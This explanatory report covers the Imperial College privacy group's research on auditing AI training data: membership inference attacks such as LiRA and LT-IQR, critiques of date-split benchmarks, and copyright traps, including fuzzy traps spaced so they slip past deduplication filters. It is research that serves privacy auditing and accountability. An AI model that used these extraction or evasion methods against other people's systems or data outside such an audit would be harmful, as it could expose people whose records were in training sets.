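# Imperial College London's Computational Privacy Group and its influence on AI privacy auditing and training-data transparency

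## What is the Computational Privacy Group, and what does it audit?

The Computational Privacy Group, part of Imperial College London's Data Science Institute, studies what datasets and AI systems reveal about the data behind them. Its members mostly try to extract private information from systems meant to protect it, and measure how often they succeed. On 17 November 2025 the group became the AI Security and Privacy Lab. The new name fits its broader research, which now also covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and attacks on AI agents.

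Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a professor who came to Imperial after a doctorate at MIT and a postdoc at Harvard, directs the group. He has spent years advising governments. The AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Team* page lists two past posts: special adviser on AI and data protection to Didier Reynders, then the EU's Justice Commissioner, and parliament-appointed expert to the Belgian data protection authority. He also advised Margrethe Vestager, the former Competition Commissioner. In October 2025 the European Commission named him Chief Technology Officer of its competition department, according to MLex's *Former commission adviser to head up EU antitrust watchdog's technology office* (2025), and a European Commission organisation chart (2026) shows him in that post in September 2026. His close ties to the EU institutions are relevant context when European bodies cite the group's papers.

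The group became known for breaking anonymisation. Organisations that share data about people usually remove names and phone numbers and treat the rest as anonymous, but what remains is often enough to identify someone. In 2019 de Montjoye, Luc Rocher and a colleague published a statistical model that estimates how likely a match on a few attributes is to be the right person, even when the dataset covers only part of the population. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. The AI Security and Privacy Lab's *News* page lists several similar results. One attack identified the right person 79% of the time in a location dataset of half a million people. Another defeated Diffix, a commercial product that protected databases by adding noise to its answers. The attack used that noise to infer people's private information.

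### How a membership inference attack works

Much of the group's work on AI models relies on a test called a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given piece of data was in its training set. Items in the training set are called members, and all others are called non-members.

Membership inference can work because of how models learn. A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each training step adjusts the model so that the tokens that actually came next in the training text become slightly more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar, facts and stock phrases. Some of it is particular to the training text, so the model predicts that text better than comparable text it wasn't trained on. This is called memorisation, and it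 comes in degrees. A model that can reproduce a page word for word has memorised it, but so has a model that predicts the page only slightly better than it would have without training on it. Even slight memorisation can be enough for membership inference.

To turn this into a test, one needs a score. The simplest is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

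$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The part inside the brackets is the model's average loss, the quantity that training pushes down. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Higher means more surprising, so a low perplexity counts as evidence of membership.

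Suppose an auditor has ten documents and already knows which five were in a model's training data. These members have perplexities of 6, 8, 11, 14 and 21, and the five non-members have perplexities of 9, 13, 17, 20 and 26. Members generally score lower, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold the auditor picks will misclassify some documents.

| Call it a member if perplexity is | Members caught | Non-members wrongly flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
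|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| under 15 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 40% |
| under 22 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 100% | 80% |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the test catches. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Moving the threshold to catch more members also flags more non-members.

AUC measures how well the test works without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. The member has the lower perplexity in 18 of them, which gives an AUC of 18/25, or 0.72.

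That sounds respectable, and it can mislead badly. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, ran several attacks on an image classifier. An attack that looked only at the model's final loss reached an AUC of 0.61, clearly better than guessing. But when they set the threshold so strictly that only one non-member in a thousand would be flagged, it caught almost no members. A much stronger attack, LiRA, had an AUC of 0.74 and at the same strict threshold caught 9.7% of them. AUC rewards being slightly right about everything. Someone who wants to name a particular record as a member has to be very right about a few, and the false positive rate governs that. A publisher who tested 1,000 unused books at a false positive rate of 40% would make 400 false accusations. (Nor do five non-members say much about small error rates: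 zero mistakes in five is compatible with a test that errs one time in ten.)

A deeper problem with raw perplexity is that low loss can mean either that the model memorised the text or just that the text is easy to predict. The non-member at 9 might be a standard software licence, which any model predicts well, and the member at 21 might be an odd poem that stayed hard even after training. Stronger attacks try to separate the two explanations by measuring how predictable the same text is to models that never trained on it. Building those other models accounts for most of the cost of a serious audit.

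### Auditing one's own model

Developers run these tests to measure how much their own models leak about individuals in the training data, such as patients whose records were used to train a medical model. Outsiders, such as authors or regulators, run them to find out what someone else's model was trained on.

The developer holds the training set, so it knows who the members are and can check every answer the attack gives. This lets it use the attack to measure how well the model protects privacy. If a strong attack picks out few members, weaker ones probably will too, and reconstructing whole records is generally harder than membership inference. European data protection authorities also treat resistance to such attacks as one factor in deciding whether a model counts as anonymous.

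The standard set-up for LiRA takes too much computation to use on a large language model. The auditor trains 256 comparison models, called shadow models, on different random selections of the data, so that for any given record, about half of them trained with it and half without. The auditor then checks which half the real model's behaviour on that record resembles more. Each shadow model takes as much computation to train as the real one, which is manageable for a small image classifier.

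In August 2025, Pollock and colleagues published a method at the USENIX Security Symposium that gets part of the answer with almost no extra computation. A model passes over its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. The method saves the loss on every record at every epoch, then ranks the records by the spread of their losses, measured as the 75th percentile minus the 25th. They call this score the loss trace interquartile range, or LT-IQR.

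One of their examples shows why the spread is informative. The model learns an ordinary picture of a frog early, and the loss falls fast and stays low. With an oddly coloured frog, the loss stays high until about epoch 70 and then collapses to nearly zero. By the end both pictures have a tiny loss, so anyone who looks only at the finished model can't tell them apart. But the model couldn't fit the odd picture using only its general idea of a frog, so it must have learned that picture in particular. Of 100 late learners of this kind, LiRA could confidently identify 29% as members, compared with 12% of outliers whose loss never fell all the way and about 5% of average pictures.

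The main experiment used 25,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. LiRA, using 256 shadow models, exposed 2,435 of them at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Those 2,435 included 92% of the 250 images that LT-IQR ranked highest. Random selection would have scored about 10%, and ranking by final loss scored 21%. LT-IQR scored between 79% and 97% with other datasets and model designs. The share of exposed images was lower when more of the ranking was included. In the top 5%, 76% of the images were exposed, and these made up 39% of all the exposed images.

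LT-IQR is close to free. Saving losses that training already computes added no measurable time. When training distorts the images at random, as it did in these experiments, the method needs an extra pass over the undistorted images, which added roughly 20% to the time for each epoch. A rival attack called RMIA did slightly better than LT-IQR (96% against 93%) when the researchers counted an image as exposed if any of three strong attacks detected it. RMIA used only two shadow models, but these took two extra training runs, while LT-IQR needs none.

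A developer with such a ranking can drop the most vulnerable records, retrain with formal privacy protections, or at least decide which candidate models deserve a full audit. The ranking doesn't show how much risk there is, because LT-IQR only orders the records and gives no natural cut-off. The ground truth also comes from other attacks, so a record that all of them miss counts as safe. Every experiment used image classifiers that went over their data 100 times. Language models usually go over most of their pre-training text only once or a few times, which would leave a far shorter trace to work with. It is still unknown whether the method works for language models, where training shadow models is least practical.

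### Cleaning the text before training

The other way to limit leakage is to remove identifying details before training starts. Many companies do this with automatic tools, and in 2026 the group returned to its earlier subject to test how well they work. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of grading these tools by the share of identifiers they remove, because it treats missing someone's gender as being as bad as missing their date of birth. The tools should instead be graded on whether anyone can still identify the person.

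To measure that, they drew 100 profiles from US census data and added invented details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then wrote texts based on the profiles: medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts. Each of 12 anonymisation tools processed every text, and another copy of GPT-4.1 tried to guess the person's details from what was left. If it recovered a direct identifier such as a phone number, the person counted as re-identified. If it recovered only indirect identifiers such as occupation or state of residence, they used the 2019 statistical model to estimate the chance of finding the right person in the whole US population, and counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above one in five.

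| Share of people re-identified | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Many tools that work by recognising standard patterns fail on unusual forms, which include slang, odd formatting and partly masked numbers. Azure does well, but it also deletes a lot of harmless text. The results in the last column are worse than they look, because the attacker misses most hints even in untouched text, which gives only 32%, and the tools barely improve on that figure.

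These stress-test figures don't represent the risk for an ordinary document, because the researchers deliberately chose people whose details single them out. The samples are also small, and one tool scored 37% on implied details, worse than doing nothing, which suggests how noisy the results are. The large gaps are harder to attribute to noise. A method in which a language model keeps rewriting the text until an attacker fails cut re-identification to 2% for plainly stated details, but only when Krčo and colleagues told it exactly which attributes to hide, a list nobody provides in real use. With Presidio's generic list, the rate was 56%. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) has since adopted the design, applying the same threshold to Malaysian population data.

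### Auditing someone else's model

An outsider doesn't have the developer's saved losses, usually can't train comparison models of the same kind, and sometimes can access the model only through a chat window or a paid interface. False positives are also more serious for an outsider, because each one is a wrong accusation rather than a slight distortion of a statistic, as it would be in an internal audit. A negative result doesn't clear the developer, because a model trained on a text can retain too faint a trace for the test to detect.

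Few people needed such a test while developers disclosed their training data. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its LLaMA models listed the training sources, including book collections, and the share of each. A month later, OpenAI withheld all details of the training data from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In July, Meta's paper on LLaMA-2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Anyone who wanted to know whether a model had been trained on a particular book or article now had to infer it from the model. To help with this, the group developed a test for whole documents in 2023 and later copyright traps, which are made-up text that an author plants in a work to make training on it easier to detect.

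Developers' silence about their training data also makes it harder for outsiders to choose a threshold and measure its false positive rate. Doing so requires some documents that were certainly in the training set and some that certainly were not, and only the developer has that list.

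## Can membership inference show that a model was trained on a document?

In 2023 the group tried to use dates to make up for the missing list. Most developers draw on the same public sources, and those sources keep growing. One is Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books. A book that was there when the developer copied the library is probably in the training set, and a book added later isn't in that copy. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, used this difference to collect labelled examples and train a detector for whole documents.

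They tried it on OpenLLaMA-7B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its training data is public, so they could check their labels. The member books came from a Project Gutenberg collection in the training data, and the non-member books were added to Project Gutenberg after February 2019. For academic papers, the cutoff between members and non-members was the end of February 2023.

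### The 2023 test

The method has four steps.

1. Run the document through the model in chunks (128 tokens worked best) and record the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next.
2. Correct each probability for rarity, because a model gives common words a higher probability whether or not it has seen the text. The best version used the formula below.
3. Take the negative logarithm of each corrected value and sort the results into a histogram with 1,000 bins. The document is now a list of 1,000 numbers, each the share of its tokens in one bin.
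4. Give these lists to a random forest, a classifier made of many small decision trees that vote. It learns from 1,600 labelled documents and then judges 400 others.

The correction in step 2 is

$$\frac{1-(p_{\max}-p)}{f},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the actual token, $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's top guess at that point, and $f$ is how often the token occurs across all the auditor's documents. In a passage of *The Brothers Karamazov*, the model gave the word "rumors" a probability of 0.088, while its top guess got 0.183. The top of the fraction is then 0.905.

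The detector reached an AUC of 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers, while older attacks designed for short passages reached at most 0.56 and 0.57 on the same documents. With the threshold set to flag 10% of non-members, the detector found 64.4% of the member books and 19.5% of the member papers. With the threshold set to flag 1% of non-members, it found 18.75% of the member books. These results are notable because the model was trained on about a trillion tokens, of which a single book is a tiny fraction.

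### How the result came undone

The first evidence of a problem with the 2023 method came from the group's next project, on copyright traps. Before planting any traps, the researchers tried the method on CroissantLLM, a French-English model, and it scored 0.513, barely better than guessing. They at first attributed this to weak memorisation, which was plausible because the model had only 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens of text.

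Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) offered a different explanation in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*. They tested Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had set aside part of the data before training, so members and non-members came from the same pool. Five common attacks scored below 0.6 almost everywhere except on computer code, even against the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members, the best attack's score on the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

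The model was the same, but the new articles had less in common with its training text. On average, 14% of their seven-word sequences also occurred in it, compared with more than 30% for the original non-members. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between two sets of text that is unrelated to whether the model trained on them. Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 2023 set-up, so they left open whether a shift fully explained the Imperial group's result.

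In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical review), the group's Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested whether splitting documents by date produces comparable sets of members and non-members. They built a classifier that guesses whether a document is a member from how often common words appear in it, without using the language model. If the two sets had been comparable, the classifier should have scored about 0.5, the same as random guessing.

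| Dataset | Attack using the model | Word counts alone | Some telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.89 (trimmed) | colored, mediæval |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia passages) | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |

The group built the first two datasets, and Weijia Shi and colleagues built the other two at about the same time, also selecting documents by date. In all four, a classifier that used no information about the model did better than the attack meant to detect the model's memory of its training data.

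Years in the text can reveal which set a document belongs to, because Wikipedia passages about events mention the year and academic papers cite recent work. The group had anticipated this problem with the Gutenberg books in 2023 and kept only those first published between 1850 and 1910. But volunteers had transcribed the two sets at different times, and the standard text they put at the start and end of each file had changed. Word counts from whole files separated the two sets almost perfectly. Cutting the first and last 10% of each book lowered the score only to 0.889, because the later additions also had fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs.

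The formula in step 2 suggests how the detector picked this up. When the actual token is also the model's top guess, the top of the fraction is exactly 1, so the value depends only on how common the token is. Even for "rumors", which the model rated poorly, the top is 0.905, close enough to 1 that the value depends almost entirely on the word's frequency. A histogram of such values is close to a blurred word count. Two other results from 2023 fit this reading. The scores hardly changed between models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, although earlier research had found that larger models memorise more. Without the correction for rarity, the books score never rose above 0.57.

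In a footnote since added to the 2023 paper, the group calls the results "technically correct" but warns that they may come from a distribution shift instead of memorisation. The warning is mild, and the abstract still concludes that accurate detection is possible. Still, the group did most of the work that undermined its own best-known result. Researchers at ETH Zurich independently reached the same conclusion in the same week, using a similar word-count test.

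### Testing on random splits

An attack that scores high on a flawed dataset might still detect memorisation as well as the flaw. To find out, Meeus and colleagues ran the attacks on data that had been randomly split before training. They used MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues had made from the Pythia data, and left out the computer code. None of the 11 attack variants scored above 0.54 on any of the six remaining kinds of text. Five of the attacks were recent, and their inventors had reported clear improvements over older methods. The group's own document-level method also did barely better than guessing on whole academic papers.

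The review's first of four remedies is a random split, which requires a developer to have set some data aside and published it. Few do. Even then, many non-members may quote, copy or closely resemble documents in the training set. Removing these overlapping documents can bring the original problem back. When Duan and colleagues discarded every non-member that shared more than a fifth of its seven-word sequences with the training data, the remaining ones were so unusual that word counts alone could distinguish them from the training data, with scores of 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on code.

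The second remedy is to insert random, unique text before training, as copyright traps do. The third is to train a finished model further on a small, randomly chosen set of documents. This takes relatively little compute and allows a fair comparison between attacks. However, it is unclear how well the results carry over to the much larger first stage of training.

As a last remedy, for models that offer none of this, an auditor can try to reduce the shift after the fact, for example by comparing only documents from just before and just after the training data ends. Economists use the same idea to study people just above and below an income limit for welfare. With papers from February and March 2023, the word-count score fell from 0.69 to 0.53, and the attacks also fell to near chance. The approach needs a known cut-off date and a source that publishes a lot every month, so it would work better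 for news articles than for crime novels. A low word-count score is only a minimum check, because a stronger classifier might still find a difference.

### Has the field followed the advice?

By September 2024, at least ten new attacks had relied on post-hoc datasets, in which researchers choose the members and non-members after a model's release, usually by date. Other researchers had used such datasets to test whether a model had unlearned something or whether a privacy protection worked, so the flaw could make a defence look better or worse than it was.

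Researchers still test membership inference attacks on benchmarks that have been criticised. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention patterns, which govern how much each token draws on the others, and reports an AUC of up to 0.996 on WikiMIA's 32-token passages. A classifier that uses only word counts gets 0.988 on the same passages, so AttenMIA's score is almost no evidence of memorisation.

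They also tested on MIMIR, which appears to follow the recommended practice, but their results suggest that they used the heavily filtered version of the benchmark, on which word counts reach 0.80 for the mathematics questions. A plain perplexity test scores 0.86 on those questions in their results, whereas Duan and colleagues measured about 0.49 for an equivalent test on a model of the same size. Their lead on general web text (about 0.7, against 0.54 for word counts) is harder to dismiss. But their main comparisons are with other attacks, and their classifier, like the 2023 detector, learns from labelled members and non-members, so it can learn any difference between the groups.

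Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) take the criticism more seriously in *G-Drift MIA*. They discuss the distribution-shift problem and, in line with the third remedy, train the models further on known members. But they didn't draw their non-members at random from the same pool. Some are questions about events after the model's original training, and others pair a real question with a wrong answer. A model that has learned some geography will give a wrong capital city a low probability even if it never trained on the right question and answer. The test can therefore measure general knowledge instead of membership.

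### How well can the strongest attacks do?

Nearly all the attacks that failed on random splits used little computation. LiRA had seemed impractical for language models because training its many comparison models takes so much computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested it on them in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Google DeepMind researchers led the study, and Igor Shilov, Matthieu Meeus and de Montjoye from the Imperial group were co-authors. The team trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random selections from C4, a large collection of web pages. Selecting the documents at random removed the distribution shift. Each attack used 128 comparison models.

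The attack had modest success. When models were trained for one pass on the usual amount of text for their size, its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. So models do retain a faint trace of individual texts after training on them once, and attacks that use less compute fail partly because of their own weaknesses. Repetition strengthens the trace. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. For a larger model, the AUC reached 0.80 after ten passes.

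LiRA's results for individual texts are even weaker grounds for an accusation. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not, even though half of all the candidates were. Retraining the model with the data in a different order could change whether LiRA flagged a particular text. Correct flags also didn't mean that the texts could easily be extracted from the model. Even the easiest of the 713 correctly flagged texts would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction.

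Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well weaker attacks can do in the same setting. It is less certain that this limit holds for commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more text. These two differences may have opposite effects, since larger models leaked more when the amount of data was fixed, while very large datasets made the attack weaker. The texts were also short, averaging about 400 tokens in one experiment, compared with 112,000 for the books in the 2023 study. A book gives an auditor much more evidence to combine, which should help in principle even if each piece is weak, but the low-compute document-level attacks that the group tried on random splits didn't succeed.

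### From a score to a proof

Even a much better attack might not convince a third party. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider an author who wants to show that a developer trained a model on a particular work. A high score from an attack counts as evidence only if the author can show that the attack has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely give such a score if the model had never trained on the work.

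The direct way to measure an attack's false positive rate for a particular work is to train the same model many times without that work and count how often the attack still flags it. LiRA approximates this, and Hayes and colleagues needed thousands of small models to run it. An author can't do this with a commercial LLM, because training is too expensive and nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data. Testing the attack on other books is a poor substitute, because the disputed book may differ from them in age, style or fame and so have a different error rate. If thousands of websites quote a novel, for example, a model may predict its sentences well without having trained on the novel itself.

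This objection goes further than the group's review, which is about whether researchers can measure how well an attack performs. A random split of the data solves that problem. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with what a flag on one particular text proves, and a good average score on other texts isn't enough to establish that. Courts and regulators often act on evidence that falls short of proof, so a flag could still justify asking a developer for its records, for instance. But they would need some known error rate to tell how much weight to give the flag.

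Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to get sound evidence. Before publishing a work, an author can plant random text in it or watermark it with a hidden signal. In both cases the author controls the random choice and can calculate how likely a false alarm is. The third way is data extraction, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, and coincidence is a poor explanation for the match. This works for text already online, but only if the model has memorised it strongly, so the faint traces that LiRA found would not be enough.

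Even when the false positive rate is known, it has to be very low, because most documents that someone might test are not in the training set. If the 2023 figures for books are accurate and a publisher tests 1,000 books, 100 of which a developer trained on, a test with a 10% false positive rate correctly flags about 64 of those 100. It also flags 90 of the other 900, so most of the flagged books were not in the training set. At a 1% false positive rate, the test gives about 19 correct flags and 9 false ones. If the detector is no better than chance, as the random splits suggest, a 10% false positive rate gives 10 correct flags and 90 false ones, and a flagged book is no more likely than any other to be in the training set.

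Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) apply the same reasoning to 13 well-known attacks in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*. They assume that 10% of the candidates are members and require at least 95% of the flags to be correct. To meet that standard while finding 18.75% of the member books, the 2023 detector would need a false positive rate of about one in a thousand. The group tested it on 200 non-members at a time, far too few to measure a rate that low.

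The review covers attacks on classifiers, mostly of images, so it offers little direct evidence about language models. Of 61 combinations of attack and dataset, 16 met the 95% standard, but none of those 16 also met the other three conditions: the target model generalises well, it performs close to the best available, and the attack takes a reasonable amount of compute. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak privacy threat and that developers who defend against it may reduce their models' accuracy unnecessarily.

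That conclusion depends partly on who runs the attack. The review treats any attack that needs two or more extra models as requiring too much computation, which makes sense for an outsider. But a hospital checking whether its own model exposes patients might be willing to train them. LiRA did meet the 95% standard on four of its five datasets.

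## Do copyright traps make training use detectable?

Early in the 20th century, some mapmakers drew phantom towns on their maps so that a rival's map showing the same town would be evidence of copying. Dictionary publishers did the same with invented words. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to training data. Detection is harder there because a model blends each text with many others and may never reproduce the trap. The owner still has to look for a faint trace in the model's predictions, as in any membership inference attack, but can choose a text likely to leave one.

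### How a trap works

The owner of a work uses a language model to generate a short text, the trap, from an empty prompt, then inserts it at many random points in the work before publishing. The owner also generates similar texts the same way but never publishes them. Since the trap appears nowhere else, a model that recognises it must have been trained on the work or a copy of it.

When a new model comes out, the owner gives each text a score:

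$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{L_{\text{model}}(x)}{L_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, and the reference model is a second model that never trained on the trap. Dividing by the reference model's loss largely cancels differences in difficulty between texts. If the published trap scores lower than the unpublished texts, the model predicts it better than expected for text it had not trained on.

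The unpublished texts serve as non-members, as later books did in the group's 2023 test. Unlike in that test, the members and non-members come from the same process, so there is no distribution shift between them.

### The CroissantLLM experiment

To test traps in a real training run, the group worked with the team behind CroissantLLM, the French-English model on which its 2023 method had failed. The researchers took 7,500 public-domain books not otherwise in the training data and planted a different trap in each. In 6,000 books, the trap was synthetic text generated by LLaMA-2 7B. The model was trained on the books twice, and they made up less than 0.04% of its training tokens.

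For each combination of length and number of copies, the test had to tell 500 planted traps from 500 similar texts that the model never saw. These are the AUCs:

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Most results in the table are close to random guessing. Even 100 copies of a 50-token trap could barely be detected, although earlier research had suggested that repetition reliably leads to memorisation. Detection also depended heavily on the reference model. For the longest and most repeated traps, the target model's loss alone gave an AUC of only 0.611.

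The results may have been weak because the model treated the traps, which were unrelated to the books around them, as noise. To test this, the researchers used the other 1,500 books, each of which contained 100 copies of a passage from the book itself. With 50-token passages the AUC was 0.492, so traps that fit their surroundings were no easier to detect.

Unpredictable traps are easier to detect than predictable ones. The researchers sorted the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies into ten groups by their perplexity under the reference model, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable group to about 0.8 for the least predictable, a correlation of 0.715. The predictable traps include a bland paragraph about a new exercise routine, while one of the unpredictable traps begins "Founded over seventieth FAR FAR and then over the year Fashion-Ralph".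 A likely reason for the difference is that surprising text causes larger adjustments to the model during training. The correlation is based on only ten points, but the traps were assigned at random, so it is better evidence than a comparison of texts that happened to be in the data.

The best result required 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, which add 100,000 tokens to a book. The books averaged about 98,000 tokens, so traps would make up just over half of the published text in a book of average length.

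Imperial's own announcement was much more optimistic. In *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained on copyrighted material*, Brogan and Ralton wrote that an owner would be able to "confidently prove" unauthorised training. The experiment doesn't support that for a single trap. An AUC of 0.748 means that in about a quarter of comparisons, a text absent from the training data looks more familiar to the model than one that appeared there 2,000 times. The paper's abstract also somewhat overstates the result by calling such traps reliably detectable.

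### Why the random choice matters

Traps let the owner calculate the false positive rate, which is unknown when an ordinary membership test flags a particular book. The AUC doesn't measure this advantage.

Suppose an owner generates 1,000 texts, draws one at random and publishes it. Later the owner scores all 1,000 on a new model and ranks them. If the model never trained on the published text, nothing sets that text apart from the other 999, and its chance of ranking first is 1 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule. With $N$ candidates, the chance that the published one ranks in the top $k$ without training is at most

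$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

For any given model, at most $k$ candidates can rank in the top $k$. The owner chose the published text without regard to the model, so the probability that it is one of those candidates is at most $k/N$. This proof holds regardless of how the developer built the model or what else was in the training data. It holds even if some candidates are easier to predict than others, because the owner chose which one to publish at random.

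The rule requires that the draw be uniformly random and that publishing the text change nothing else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with Harry Potter. If J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was equally likely, "Harry Potter" would still be more familiar to a model that never trained on the novels, because reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites are full of the name. A trap can meet this condition because nonsense hidden on a web page attracts no such coverage.

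Zhang and colleagues note that the group's 2024 paper has no ranking test and no bound on the false positive rate. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) go further and say that traps lack the randomness such a test requires. That seems too harsh, since the group generated its traps at random and set similar texts aside. An owner could run the ranking test on the same kind of material by first fixing a list of texts and then drawing from it at random. The owner couldn't pick the strangest text by hand, but could restrict the whole list to strange texts before the draw. To convince anyone else, the owner would also need a record of the list and the draw made before the model was trained.

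A test can have a known false positive rate and still miss most of the traps a model trained on. If the scores of planted and unpublished texts follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.748 implies that a trap the model trained on would rank first among 1,000 texts only about 2% of the time. The owner could trust that result, but would usually get no usable evidence.

Combining traps from several works makes detection much easier. Suppose a publisher puts a different trap in each of 20 works and keeps one unpublished twin of each trap. If a model hasn't trained on the works, each trap has an even chance of scoring lower than its twin. If it has, and the effect is as strong as in CroissantLLM, about three in four traps should score lower, or 15 of the 20. Chance alone would produce at least 15 about 2% of the time. With 100 works, the expected number is 75, and chance would produce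 at least that many less than once in a million attempts. These figures assume that the developer used every work and that each work contains 1,000 copies of its trap. A positive result would show that the model trained on some of the collection, but not which works.

### Deduplication

Developers often remove repeated text before training because repetition wastes computation and encourages memorisation. This can defeat a trap that depends on 1,000 identical copies. In 2024 the group replied that most developers remove only duplicate documents, so passages repeated across different documents remain. Finer deduplication takes a lot of computation and can damage useful text.

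Some developers remove repeated text from training data, typically by deleting any run of at least 50 tokens that appears elsewhere. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried such a filter on 25 identical passages about as long as the Imperial group's best traps. A single pass removed roughly half of them.

The group responded by making each copy slightly different. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted ten copies of a 100-token trap in each of 100 books, then fine-tuned the already trained CroissantLLM on the books. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only to 0.87, while replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59.

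The position of the replacements matters too. With four replacements at random positions, the longest run of tokens that any two copies shared averaged 61, long enough for a 50-token filter to catch. Spacing the four replacements evenly cut this average to 41, so a trap can get past the filter, and left the AUC at 0.86.

These AUCs are not comparable with those from the original experiment. The fine-tuning data came to 8.7 million tokens, against 3 trillion in the full training run, so ten copies made up a far larger share of the data. The experiment does show how much fuzzy copies raise the AUC compared with exact ones.

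The later version of the work, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye's *The mosaic memory of large language models* (*Nature Communications*, January 2026), mainly measures how much a fuzzy copy contributes to memorisation compared with an exact copy. It tested four other models from EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, a fuzzy copy contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact one. With half the tokens replaced, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. If the first ratio held in full pre-training, which neither version tests, an owner would need about 1,600 fuzzy copies to match 1,000 exact ones.

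The group changed its view of how much coherent replacements matter between the versions. In 2024 it reported that replacements that made sense in context improved memorisation, and called this coherence important. In 2026 it found that the effect was modest and concluded that models mostly remember the particular words. Complete paraphrases contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and seemed to do so mainly through the words they shared with the original. For someone designing a trap, making a few scattered changes is a better trade-off than rewriting it.

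The group has also changed its mind about the original traps. In the 2026 paper, it writes that common deduplication methods would "trivially" remove them. That is true if a developer filters repeated passages, but evidence in the same paper partly supports the older reply. SlimPajama, a public training dataset of 627 billion tokens, still contains more than 700,000 sequences that occur at least 1,000 times, even though its makers had removed near-identical documents. Whether an exact trap survives depends on which kind of deduplication the developer uses, and an owner usually can't find that out.

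### Hidden text, filters and closed models

Few novelists would accept trap text inserted a thousand times in a book. Websites can use traps more easily, because they can put the text in a part of the page that browsers don't display. The group tested this with Apache Nutch, the crawler software behind Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The crawler collected the hidden text, which is encouraging, but a developer's software may later discard hidden elements when it extracts the article from the page.

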